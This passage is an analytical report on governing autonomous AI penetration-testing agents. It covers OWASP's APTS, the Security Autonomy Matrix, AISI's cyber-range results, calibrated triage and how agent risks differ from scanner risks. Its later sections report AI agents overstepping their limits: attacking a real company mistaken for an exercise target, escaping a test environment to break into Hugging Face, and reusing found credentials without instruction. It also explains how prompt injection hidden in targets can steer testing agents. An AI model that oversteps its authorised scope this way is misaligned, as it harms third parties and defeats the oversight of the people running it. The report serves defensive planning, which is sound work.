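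OWASP's *APTS* is also still a young document. OWASP classes it as an Incubator project, and the separate *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard*, whose drafters work in alignment with the Cloud Security Alliance, calls it an early-stage draft. Its text can change without a new version number. One copy of OWASP's introduction lists ten optional practices and a later copy of *APTS* lists thirteen, but both are labelled version 0.1.0. A contract that cites *APTS* should therefore give a date as well as a version.

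### The Security Autonomy Matrix

APTS gives a tool one autonomy level for a test or a target, but a single tool may take several kinds of action during that work. Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance feared that a separate level for each kind of action would be unwieldy. In August 2026, however, security practitioner Lenny Zeltser published the Security Autonomy Matrix, which records such levels in one table. Each row covers one recurring job and states how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, what harm remains possible, and when the decision expires.

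Many organisations have no such record. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI, 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security work under a strict policy, and another 39% reported using it informally with no policy. At a company in the second group, anyone who wants to know what an agent may do has to look through its settings or ask whoever set it up.

The matrix has five levels. At Manual, a person does the work without AI. At Advisory, the agent recommends or drafts and a person acts. At Supervised, the agent acts, but a person approves each action first. At Conditional, it acts alone within set limits and a person handles the exceptions. At Independent, it acts alone and people audit the results. Zeltser numbers these L0 to L4, so they are easy to confuse with OWASP's levels. Both systems call L2 "Supervised", but an OWASP L2 tool may take many steps between approvals,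 while a Supervised agent in the matrix needs approval before each one.

An organisation sets one of these levels for each of five classes of action:

- **Read:** looking at data, such as logs or source code.
- **Write:** changing something in a way that the agent can reverse.
- **Send:** communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent.
- **Spend:** committing money or other resources.
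- **Delete:** removing something that the agent can't put back by itself.

Write and delete are the hardest to tell apart. The matrix classifies an action as a write if the agent could undo, in the same system, every change the action makes, with the permissions it already has and without a saved copy. If any change fails this test, the action is a delete.

Cutting a computer off from the network counts as a write, because the agent can reconnect it. Ending a running program counts as a delete, because restarting it doesn't recover the contents of its memory. Moving a suspicious file to quarantine is also a delete, because the file can only be restored from a saved copy. Backups don't change an action's class, because they may fail or expire, but they can justify giving the agent more freedom. For example, a company might let an agent delete emails without approval if an administrator can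 restore them, and record the backup as the safeguard.

The test is useful because people can apply it before the agent runs, and the answer doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its target. But it doesn't measure how bad the result would be. Giving a stranger administrator rights counts as a write because the agent can withdraw them, but the stranger may have copied the customer database by then. The autonomy level should therefore start from the class but also reflect how many people or systems a mistake would affect and whether someone could repair it before the damage spread.

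Other rules in the matrix make it strict for penetration testing. An action that falls into two classes gets the lower of their levels. A program is classified by what it might do, so if nobody can predict its effects, a person has to inspect and approve each run. Where an agent reads material that outsiders control, the risk of prompt injection means that costly or irreversible actions should stay at Supervised or below, unless the organisation can tighten the agent's limits. In the attack phase, an agent often writes new code, runs it against a live system and reads the response. On production systems, graduated autonomy therefore comes close to requiring approval for each consequential action, at least until the client can narrow what the agent can reach.

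### How an agent gains and loses freedom

Every permission in the matrix has an expiry date. If nobody renews a row in time, any permission above Supervised drops to Supervised, and the agent has to ask before each action it used to take alone, including reading. This inconvenience is meant to get the attention of the responsible person, who is supposed to base the renewal on the agent's recent record. A new version of the underlying model triggers an early review, because the record covers only the old version.

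Zeltser compares graduated autonomy to the training of doctors, who perform procedures under supervision before they do them alone. In one of his invented examples, an agent needs an analyst's approval each time it disconnects a computer that seems infected. After a quarter without mistakes, it could be allowed to disconnect up to five workstations per incident by itself if the evidence of infection is strong. After two mistakes in a quarter, it would need approval again.

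Whether a quarter is long enough depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose an agent has exploited 20 weaknesses on live systems without harming any of them. If each attempt carried the same independent risk *p* of harm, the chance of 20 harmless attempts would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%, so 20 successes don't rule out an agent that damages one system in every eight. To rule out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence, the client would need about 300 harmless attempts, and few clients will reach that number before the vendor changes the model.

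An agent's good record is strong evidence about frequent, minor actions but weak evidence about rare, serious ones. Even for frequent actions, the record can mislead if a reviewer was stopping the bad ones. The agent's error count should therefore include every request a reviewer refused, since the agent would have made those mistakes alone. For rare, serious actions, the case for autonomy has to rest mainly on limits enforced by software, because they hold whether or not the agent's good record was luck.

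Writing an autonomy level in a table doesn't enforce it, and Zeltser concedes that few products can require approval for one class of action while letting another run. If the organisation can't enforce a level through software or a manual check, he recommends lowering it to one that it can enforce. An agent with several jobs should have a separate account for each, or the most permissive level will in practice apply to all of them.

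Teams of agents make enforcement harder. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* criticises APTS for assuming that a platform makes decisions as a single unit, when one agent may explore the network, another choose the targets and a third write the attack code. An L1 agent and an L3 agent could work on the same test. The matrix therefore bars an agent from using another agent to do something it couldn't do itself. An agent with permission only to explore could suggest a target, but it could not have another agent carry out an attack on its behalf.

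### An online shop

Suppose an online bicycle shop wants an agent to look for flaws. The shop has a staging copy of its website with invented customers. The copy can't send email or reach the shop's payment processor, and the shop restores it from a saved version every night. The table gives one reasonable set of permitted levels, using the names from the matrix. The last column gives the nearest level in APTS.

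| Action | Class | Permitted level | Main condition | APTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading design documents | Read | Independent | The agent sees only the website's plans, and the shop has agreed which outside companies may process them | None |
| Reading code | Read | Independent | Someone has removed passwords and keys from the code | None |
| Probing staging | Read, write, delete | Conditional | Software blocks every address except the staging copy and limits the rate of requests | L3 |
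| Exploiting a flaw in production | Write, sometimes delete | Supervised | An employee who knows the live system approves each attempt | L2, with extra approval |
| Reporting to an outside supplier | Send | Advisory | The agent drafts the report, and a person checks and sends it | None |
| Merging a fix | Write, sometimes delete | Supervised | A developer reads the change and its test results | None |

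The agent reads the plans and the code and suspects that a customer can use the same discount voucher twice. It may test this on the staging copy without asking. If it damages the orders there, the damage counts as a delete, because only the saved version can bring them back. The shop still allows the test because the orders are invented and the copy returns to normal overnight. This depends on the staging copy being as isolated as the shop believes. If it contained real customers' details or its test orders reached the real warehouse, the shop would have to lower the agent's level of autonomy.

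Confirming the flaw in production would mean placing a real order, which is a write but also sends a message to the payment company. The shop keeps all messages to outsiders at Advisory, and the combined action takes the lower level, so a person has to place the order. The shop might reasonably skip this step if the live website runs the same code as the staging copy, because one more successful order would add little to what the agent has already found.

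The flaw is in a voucher program from an outside supplier. The agent drafts a report, and an employee checks it before sending it, because the shop can't take back a mistaken accusation or a customer's name included by accident. The agent also writes a temporary fix. Merging it into the shared code normally counts as a write, since a developer can restore the earlier version. But if the shop's system publishes merged code automatically, and the fix wipes old vouchers from the live database, the merge counts as a delete. So the developer needs to know what happens after the merge as well as what is in the code.

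Three weeks later, the agent tries to reach the live website during a test of the staging copy, and the software blocks it. No customer is affected, but the shop's table lists a blocked attempt as a reason to reopen the decision. The shop lowers the agent's autonomy for probing staging to Supervised while someone investigates. If the agent followed an ordinary link that a developer left on a staging page, the shop can remove the link and restore the previous level. If the agent ignored a clear instruction, the shop should keep approving its actions for longer.

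Even if the agent does the design review in the table's first row flawlessly, it may pass the confidential plans it reads to the company that runs its language model. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* faults APTS for not requiring vendors to disclose where this data is processed. OWASP does list data handling and disclosure of the model under supply chain trust, so the gap may be smaller than the paper suggests. The shop should still get the vendor to state in writing where its plans will be processed.

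### Fixed scope and new targets

The strongest objection in *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* is to the OWASP standard's requirements on scope. One calls for "immutable" enforcement of scope that even a compromised agent could not alter. Another calls for an L4 tool to adjust its scope and discover targets as it goes. The paper argues that nobody can build a fixed scope for a tool whose purpose is to expand it, and that the standard doesn't explain how a tool could meet both requirements.

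The two rules do fit together if "scope" means something different in each. The owner's authorisation can stay fixed while the agent's list of targets changes within it. For example, the bicycle shop might authorise tests of every machine under its own web address except the payment page. An agent that discovers a forgotten server under that address could add it to the list, but it could not add the voucher supplier's server. The fixed limit is a Tier 1 obligation, while adjusting the targets within it is a Tier 3 recommendation.

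This answer works only if the outer limit matches what the shop owns, and web addresses are a poor guide to ownership. An address that looks like the shop's may lead to a supplier's computer, which the shop has no right to attack. Cloud companies also reassign addresses, so one that led to the shop's machine on Monday may lead to a stranger's on Friday. OWASP has separate requirements for rechecking the scope during a test and for short-lived cloud machines, but software cannot determine who owns a server if the records are wrong.

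A client could also set a fixed limit that is too wide to restrict much. "Everything the company owns", for example, is fixed but includes the payroll system. For an L4 tool, the list of exclusions therefore matters more than the list of permitted targets. A client that can't write a good exclusion list doesn't know its own systems well enough to permit L4, and should ask the agent to report new targets rather than test them.

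### Code review and design review

APTS covers only penetration testing. According to Astra Security, it excludes manual tests, bug bounty programs, human-led red teaming, and conventional tools that scan source code or a running application. It doesn't cover design review either. APTS therefore sets no tiers or autonomy levels for an agent that reviews plans or code.

This makes sense for conventional scanners, but less so for an agent that reads code, runs it to confirm a suspected flaw and merges its own fix. A vendor could also avoid the standard by selling such an agent as a code scanner. In the shop's table, four of the six rows have no level in APTS, and two of those four, the report to the supplier and the merge, can cause irreversible harm.

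The matrix covers these jobs, since its classes apply to any action, but it is only a way of recording an organisation's decisions. It doesn't list the safeguards a vendor must provide or include a procedure for an outsider to check them. A buyer of a code review agent can instead borrow some of OWASP's Tier 1 rules that don't depend on the type of test: a human decision before irreversible actions, a safe default when nobody answers, and a list of permitted actions enforced outside the model. For an agent that only reads and comments, the important limits are on which files it can open and where their contents go.

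## The case for agents running whole tests, with people reviewing afterwards

Some people would let an agent run a whole test without stopping for approval, even on a production system. They would have people set the agent's goal and scope beforehand and judge its findings afterwards.

XBOW's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting*, a page for potential customers, predicts that organisations with manual checkpoints will struggle to keep pace with attackers who use AI, because those attackers don't pause for someone to review each step. It concludes that a human in the loop "can even turn into a liability". XBOW sells autonomous tests, so it gains when clients drop their checkpoints.

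Other evidence makes the argument stronger than XBOW's own version. In Anthropic's experiment, people who approved commands one at a time refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, so a client who gives up that kind of approval may lose little. Long runs are also hard to follow, and an approver who sees one command out of thousands may not know what the agent will do with the result. They might do more good by spending an hour on the scope before the test and a day on the findings after it.

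However, XBOW compares its approach with tests in which a person checks the agent's work at each step. Most supporters of human approval want far fewer checks, and a test that stops only for irreversible actions is much faster.

### What people still do

XBOW expects people to keep a role in penetration testing because they understand the client's business and can devise complicated attacks. It recommends that people help set the scope and guardrails, review the results, take on unusual cases and step in if something goes wrong. Other agents check each finding before a person sees it.

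People need to write the goal more carefully when nobody will approve the agent's steps. If the bicycle shop tells an agent to "get into the orders database", the agent might reset an employee's password and lock that employee out. A better goal would specify what counts as enough proof of access, such as reading one order the shop created for the test, and would forbid changes to anyone's account.

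After the test, someone has to reproduce the findings, decide which ones matter to the business, and read the log for anything the agent did outside the scope. They may also need to remove accounts or files that the agent left behind. This review can limit the consequences of a bad action, but it can't prevent one. XBOW itself says one benefit of checking each step is that the agent has little chance of going out of scope. It says clients can trust its own agents because of their guardrails, but gives no figures for how often the guardrails work.

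### An unaided attack on a hardened network

The best evidence that agents can complete an attack alone comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest simulated network, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but did not plant one in this network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had been through threat modelling and a security design review.

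AISI gave three OpenAI models a goal, administrative control of the research systems, and no help in reaching it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run.

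Models have improved quickly. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the two Astra models went beyond known attacks by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This supports letting agents run whole tests for two reasons. An agent can do much of the work clients hire specialists to do, and approving each step is harder because the approver would have to judge original research in the middle of an experiment.

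Zorz and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) list conditions that made the test easier or harder than an attack on a real company:

| Condition in the test | What a real attack might involve | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Automated protection, but nobody watching the network | A security team that notices the intrusion and responds | Easier |
| A setup error that gave access to internal systems from the start, though no passwords | Breaking in from outside first | Easier |
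| One built-in Windows protection switched off, because it didn't work well in the simulation | The protection switched on | Easier |
| No internet access | Looking up known flaws and downloading tools | Harder |
| A small network with no cloud services, old systems or real users | More ways in, but more to search | Unclear |

Because of the setup error, the result covers only moving through a network after gaining a foothold, and AISI plans to test the two stages separately. Thesis9 also reports AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling", because success in one simulation doesn't reveal the most a model can do. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the runs were independent, the true rate is above 78% with 95% confidence. They are weaker evidence about other networks, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company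 that evaluates models' attack skills, found a lower success rate on real software and hardware. The model completed 39% of the challenges that Irregular classes as hard, and none in its top class.

AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks, so a testing firm can't assume the public version will perform as well. OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals, but only to security users it has approved, and it monitors what they do.

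For a client, the most important limit is that AISI counted a run as a success if the model gained control of the research systems, regardless of any disruption it caused. A model that disabled half the company's machines on the way would have scored the same as one that disturbed nothing. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can finish a test without help, but no evidence that it can do so safely.

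### More recorded flaws and faster changes

Scarfone and colleagues thought in 2008 that one penetration test a year might be enough. Software and the list of known flaws now change much faster than they did then.

New entries in CVE, the public catalogue of flaws in software products, more than doubled in 2026. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another source counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI, though VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and so benefits from concern about them.

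Many recorded flaws existed before anyone reported them, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that software has become worse. But once a flaw is listed publicly, attackers can read about it too. A company that last tested its systems in January hasn't checked them for the tens of thousands of flaws recorded since.

This is a good reason to test more often, but a weaker reason to use an autonomous agent, because a conventional scanner can already compare a company's software with the catalogue every night. An agent is more useful for working out which matches an attacker could exploit on the company's machines, and for finding flaws in the company's own code, which the catalogue seldom covers. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams need to know which flaws attackers are using, which of their own systems are exposed, and what a break-in would do to the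 business. An agent can help identify the exposed systems, but people at the company have to supply most of the knowledge about the business.

More frequent tests find new flaws sooner as software changes. If developers introduce flaws at random times and each test finds every flaw present, a flaw goes undetected on average for half the interval between tests, which is six months with yearly tests and three and a half days with weekly tests. XBOW describes agents that work continuously, and puts the price of a traditional test at around $30,000, which few companies could pay every week. AISI's median of $168 makes frequent tests look affordable, although it covers only model use, not the people who set the scope and check the results.

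Approval reduces this saving. In the invented example from the case for approval, a person took 4 hours 10 minutes to review the 25 irreversible actions in one test. Weekly tests would take that person about 217 hours a year, which many companies could manage. Daily tests would take about 1,520 hours, close to a full-time job. Companies can therefore require approval and still test production frequently, but they can't test it continuously unless the agent needs to take very few irreversible actions.

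A company can avoid much of this drawback by running the continuous tests on a staging copy, where almost everything can be undone. It would then need approval only for the occasional check on the live system. The case for dropping approval on the live system is strongest for tests that look for flaws a staging copy can't reveal, such as a mistake in the live servers' configuration.

### Deciding which findings a person sees

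An agent that tests continuously also reports continuously, so a person who approves nothing during the run may still have more findings than they have time to read. In *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (September 2026), the independent researcher dos Santos proposed a way to choose which findings to read. A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools and enforces its limits. Dos Santos develops the open-source harness NeuroSploit and used it in the study.

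In many harnesses, the language model that carried out an attack also judges whether it worked, and it tends to accept its own account. Dos Santos proposes giving this judgement to a separate, smaller decision model that can't write text. It uses the evidence to assign probabilities to three verdicts: confirmed, needs review and rejected.

The probabilities are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers group the model's past predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model gave ten findings an 80% chance of being real and only five were, the gap for that group would be 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

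Developers can train a model towards calibration by penalising it with the square of the difference between the probability it gives that a finding is real and the outcome, which is 1 for a real finding and 0 for a false one. Suppose that 70% of findings with a certain kind of evidence are real. A model that always answers 100% for these findings has an average penalty of 0.3, while one that answers 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the model answers *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerated confidence raises it.

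Confidence thresholds then determine who handles each finding. In one of dos Santos's scenarios, the harness reports a finding automatically if its chance of being confirmed is above 85%, sends it to a person if the chance is between 50% and 85%, and discards it if the chance of rejection is above 70%. Dos Santos estimates that a person would see about a quarter of the findings.

The right thresholds depend on the cost of a human review (*r*), the cost of reporting a false finding (*f*) and the cost of missing a real one (*m*). If a finding has a probability *p* of being real, reporting it without review costs less on average than reviewing it when (1 − *p*)*f* is less than *r*. Discarding it costs less when *pm* is less than *r*.

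Dos Santos estimates that a review takes ten minutes of an analyst's time and costs $15. If a false report wastes $100 of a developer's time, the harness should automatically report findings that are more than 85% likely to be real, as it does in the scenario. The threshold for discarding findings, a 70% chance of being false, is harder to justify. Discarding a finding that has a 30% chance of being real saves money only if a missed flaw costs less than $50. If a missed flaw costs $10,000, the harness should discard a finding only when the chance that it is real is below 0.15%. A client who cares about missed flaws should therefore have a person review far more of the rejected findings than the scenario allows.

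The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Dos Santos ran NeuroSploit once with the decision model and once without it, on one practice website with 13 planted flaws:

| | Without the decision model | With the decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 10 | 9 |
| Findings reported | 16 | 18 |
| Findings rated critical | 5 | 2 |
| Time | 32 min 12 s | 26 min 53 s |

The study included only one run of each kind, so chance could explain all of these differences, as dos Santos acknowledges. The study also didn't measure calibration on security findings. The two decision models it discusses have published calibration errors of 0.246 and 0.081, but these come from different tasks, so nobody yet knows whether findings given 85% confidence in a penetration test are correct 85% of the time.

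A reviewer who reads only the findings rated serious can miss a critical flaw, as happened to one finding in the study. The website had a flaw that let any customer read the administrator's password. NeuroSploit recorded the proof in the wrong field, so the decision model received an empty one and the severity fell from critical to low. The rating returned to critical after Dos Santos corrected the recording error. The paper also warns that a hostile website could include text that leads the decision model to dismiss real flaws.

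Even if the decision model worked perfectly, dos Santos sees four gaps before penetration testing could be fully autonomous:

- **Checking repairs.** The system would have to repeat a test after a repair and compare the evidence, to confirm that the flaw has gone.
- **Managing scope.** It would have to handle newly discovered machines correctly, which takes more than a list of permitted addresses.
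- **Operating safely.** It would have to guarantee that it can't cause an unintended outage, lose data or leave the scope. Dos Santos thinks that this requires formal verification, a mathematical proof about the actions that the harness can take.
- **Satisfying regulators.** Its results would have to meet the standards of evidence in security rules, which would require audits of its calibration and an agreed approach to liability.

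Dos Santos expects calibrated decisions to help with repairs and regulators, but not to solve problems of scope or safety. For example, the decision model's estimate of a 99% chance that an attack worked might be correct even though the attack took the client's website offline.

### Whether attackers' speed justifies equal freedom

XBOW argues that testers should work more freely because attackers work fast. But even if testers need to match attackers' speed, they aren't entitled to the same freedom, because attackers don't have to keep the target running. Some attackers avoid crashes so that nobody notices them, and others want to cause as much disruption as they can, but both can accept a high rate of accidents. A criminal who attacks 1,000 companies and accidentally crashes servers at 100 of them may still make a profit, while a testing firm with that record would soon have no clients.

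A tester also doesn't need all of that freedom, because the client can provide the source code, design documents and a staging copy, while an outside attacker usually has to experiment on the live system. An agent can read the code and design documents without waiting for a person's approval, because reading them can't crash anything.

The time that matters runs from a flaw's appearance to its repair, so the tester does not have to beat the attacker within a single run. Approval takes up only part of that time. Suppose approval lengthens a test from one day to two, and the developers then take 30 days to fix what it found. Dropping approval would shorten the whole process from 32 days to 31. Companies with a backlog of unfixed flaws would gain more from faster repairs than from dropping approval.

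Defenders of letting agents run whole tests can reply that finding flaws late also does harm. If an agent waits over a weekend for approval and a criminal exploits a flaw it would have found, the tester's caution does not help the customers whose data leaks. A client who counts only the damage done by agents will overestimate how safe it is to require approval.

Recent figures give this reply some support. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The group recorded 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). It attributes the increase mainly to attackers who quickly turn serious, already public flaws into working attacks. Attackers may also soon have better models.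 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

On the other hand, attackers never use most flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, cites a VulnCheck researcher who thought in July that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. In November, VulnCheck put the share of all recorded flaws that had been exploited at about 1.4%.

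Suppose that a flaw has a 1.4% chance of being exploited at a particular company within a year, spread evenly over the days. One day's delay then adds a risk of roughly 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. The 1.4% assumption favors acting without waiting, because VulnCheck counts a flaw as exploited if attackers have used it anywhere. If a break-in would cost the company 100 times as much as a crashed server, skipping a day's wait for approval makes sense only if the agent's action has less than about a 1 in 260 chance of crashing the server. Some actions are that safe, but the client would need evidence of that.

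The answer changes when attackers are already using a flaw. If the chance of a break-in were 2% a day, the same company should skip the wait even for an action that was certain to crash the server, because the expected loss from waiting would be twice the loss from the crash. Better still, it could have someone on call who answers within minutes, or approve in advance one specific, tested check for the agent to run on the live system. The company could do either and still supervise the rest of the test.

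## How the risks of AI agents differ from those of scanners

Rules for automated security tools mostly limit which addresses a tool may contact, when it may run and which checks it may use. These rules suit scanners, whose behaviour depends on their settings. They are also useful for AI agents, but they leave gaps where an agent's behaviour depends on what it finds during the test.

### What a scanner can do wrong

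A scanner can overload a system with traffic. Scarfone and colleagues warn that heavy scanning can slow a badly configured network or make it lose data, and that some scans make older machines fail. The risk falls as the traffic gets closer to normal use. An inexperienced user may also leave an unsafe check switched on, such as a test of whether a machine can withstand a denial-of-service attack.

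False positives often come from incomplete information. IBM's *False positives management* gives the example of a web server that displays its version as 2.2.15 when the installed version is 2.2.15-39, which includes a security fix. A scanner that checks only the displayed version may report a flaw that has already been fixed.

A tester can point a scanner at the wrong address. With wireless networks this can happen even without a typing error, because the tester may pick up the signal from a neighbouring company's device. Scarfone and colleagues therefore recommend locating a device before scanning it.

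Scanners and AI agents can both attack the wrong company, but an agent can do so even when every setting is correct. Scope is therefore not a problem unique to autonomous operation, although OWASP describes it that way, along with resistance to manipulation and the other problems its standard covers.

### Steps and code that nobody chose in advance

AWS advertises a testing agent that builds a custom attack plan for each application as the application responds. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a tool adapts like this, using entropy, which expresses unpredictability in bits. A choice between two equally likely plans has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely plans has 3 bits. The score is *I*/*H*, where *H* is the entropy of a tool's plans and *I* is the part of that entropy that the tool's observations explain.

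The researchers suggest estimating the score by comparing how much a tool's plans vary between targets with how much they vary when the tool repeats a test on one target. For example, an agent might use eight plans equally often across many websites, but only two of them, equally often, on any one site. Its plans then vary by 3 bits overall and by 1 bit on a single site. What the agent finds on a site accounts for the other 2 bits, so it scores two thirds. A scanner that always runs the same checks in the same order scores 0, even if it contains a language model.

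The closest a scanner comes to changing its plan is switching modes, which its user controls. ZAP (2026), the project behind a free website scanner of the same name, aims to keep exploring a site strictly separate from attacking it. It moved an extension that looks for flaws from exploration into the attack mode. A client who permits only exploration can therefore leave the attack mode off. An agent with a command line can explore and attack with the same tool, so there may be no equivalent switch.

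An agent may also write new code during the test, and that code has not been tried on other systems. A scanner's checks usually have, so its makers have had a chance to learn which checks cause crashes. Human testers sometimes write their own attacks too, and Scarfone and colleagues advise them to send specially built network traffic at night or at the weekend, because it can crash a system. Testers know when they are about to send such traffic, but an agent might send it at any point, so a client who wants the same protection has to restrict the whole run to those hours.

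### Instructions hidden in the target

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and doesn't reliably distinguish between them. Noumi and colleagues mention comments in code, web pages and documents as places where someone could leave instructions for the agent. Even a website with a trustworthy owner can contain text from strangers, such as product reviews. Researchers have published successful prompt injections against testing agents.

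A target can mislead a scanner too. Administrators sometimes change the version number a server sends, to hide what it is running, and the scanner may then report the wrong flaws. But the scanner only compares the text with known patterns, so the text can't make it test a different company's systems.

Noumi and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "only test the authorised host" is a request rather than a control. If nothing else enforces the limit, the chance that the agent breaks it is at least as high as the chance that an injection succeeds. A small chance can also add up during a long test. If an injection worked on 2% of the occasions when an agent read it, and the agent met it on 50 pages, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming that each reading was independent. (The researchers build and operate a testing platform, Inspectra, which enforces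 such limits in separate software.)

### One name, two companies

Suppose the online bicycle shop is called Larkfield Cycles, and an unrelated firm abroad has the same name. The test plan gives the shop's name and the address of its staging copy.

A scanner contacts whatever address someone typed and doesn't use the name. If that person had looked up the shop and copied the foreign firm's address by mistake, the scanner would target the wrong company for the whole test. But a colleague could catch the mistake beforehand by comparing one line of the settings with the plan.

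An agent uses the target's name as well as its address. If the staging copy goes down on the first evening, a scanner reports that the machine didn't answer. The agent may look for another way to finish the job, search for "Larkfield Cycles" and find the foreign firm's website. Because the name matches and the site responds, the agent may conclude that the site is part of the test. If the tester is lucky, the agent opens the public home page, notices that the prices are in another currency and asks what to do. Otherwise it starts an attack. Checking the settings wouldn't reveal the problem in either case, because nobody typed a wrong address.

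In 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 did attack a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the instructions set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with different evidence in front of the model:

| What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model kept using the company's system |
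|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly always only to read |
| A firm note to the model forbidding access | 0% |

Giving the model more proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that it was. When Anthropic asked, the model said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. It had wrongly inferred permission from a matching name and a working connection. A test plan that gives only the target's name could lead a model to make the same mistake.

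The search for the second Larkfield began because the original task had become impossible. A scanner stops at the end of its list, but an agent that fails may try something else, and clients are partly paying for this persistence. Persistence also contributed to the best-known incident of 2026, in which an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes the agent as pursuing its objective far beyond what the researchers intended.

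Anthropic's replays of another incident indicate that persistence depends partly on whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop. The company gave a research model a command for ending its task without penalty if the environment failed. The model then always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was down. A reminder of the scope also helped, but the effect wore off quickly. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it.

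### Credentials and mistaken beliefs

A scanner logs in with the passwords its operator supplied, but an agent may also use passwords it finds, and each one can give it access to something the client didn't have in mind when approving the test. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports the view of Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, that a long-running AI task can gain new abilities and create new risks as it proceeds. Alabi thinks each such change should prompt a reassessment of which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue.

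In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four older models each attack the same practice server 100 times. The server ran three weak services, one of which held a file of login details. Qwen2.5-coder tried those details on another service in 57% of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, although no instruction suggested it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never did. These results don't establish whether the models themselves differ, because Erdem's software let some of them see more of their earlier work than others. Human testers also try the passwords they find on other services, and clients often want to know whether they work. But a password from a staging copy may also open the live system, so the client should decide in advance whether the agent may try it there.

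An agent carries assumptions, as well as passwords, into later steps. A scanner can misidentify a machine's operating system and run the wrong checks on it, but the error normally affects only that machine's results. An agent's early mistake may affect how it interprets everything it sees afterwards. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet but kept describing it as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the outputs from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

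An agent can also lose information from earlier in a test, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Noumi and colleagues consider a model with room for 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If fixed instructions take up 12,000 tokens and each phase of a test adds 28,000, the remaining 188,000 tokens hold about 6.7 phases. During the seventh phase, the record of the first starts to drop out. The researchers saw this problem in their own platform when an agent wrote a report that contradicted its earlier evidence and described files it had never opened.

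### Different results from the same test

A scanner run twice against an unchanged target, with the same settings and database, should give much the same results. An agent may not, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. In Erdem's experiment, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies in 100 runs against the same server and broke into all three services in 56 of the runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was steadier, with 48 strategies and 85 complete successes.

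*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) reports that repeated runs of the same AI prototype on the same system find different weaknesses. Running the test several times can reveal more of them, but it takes more time and money, and on a live system each run repeats the risk of damage.

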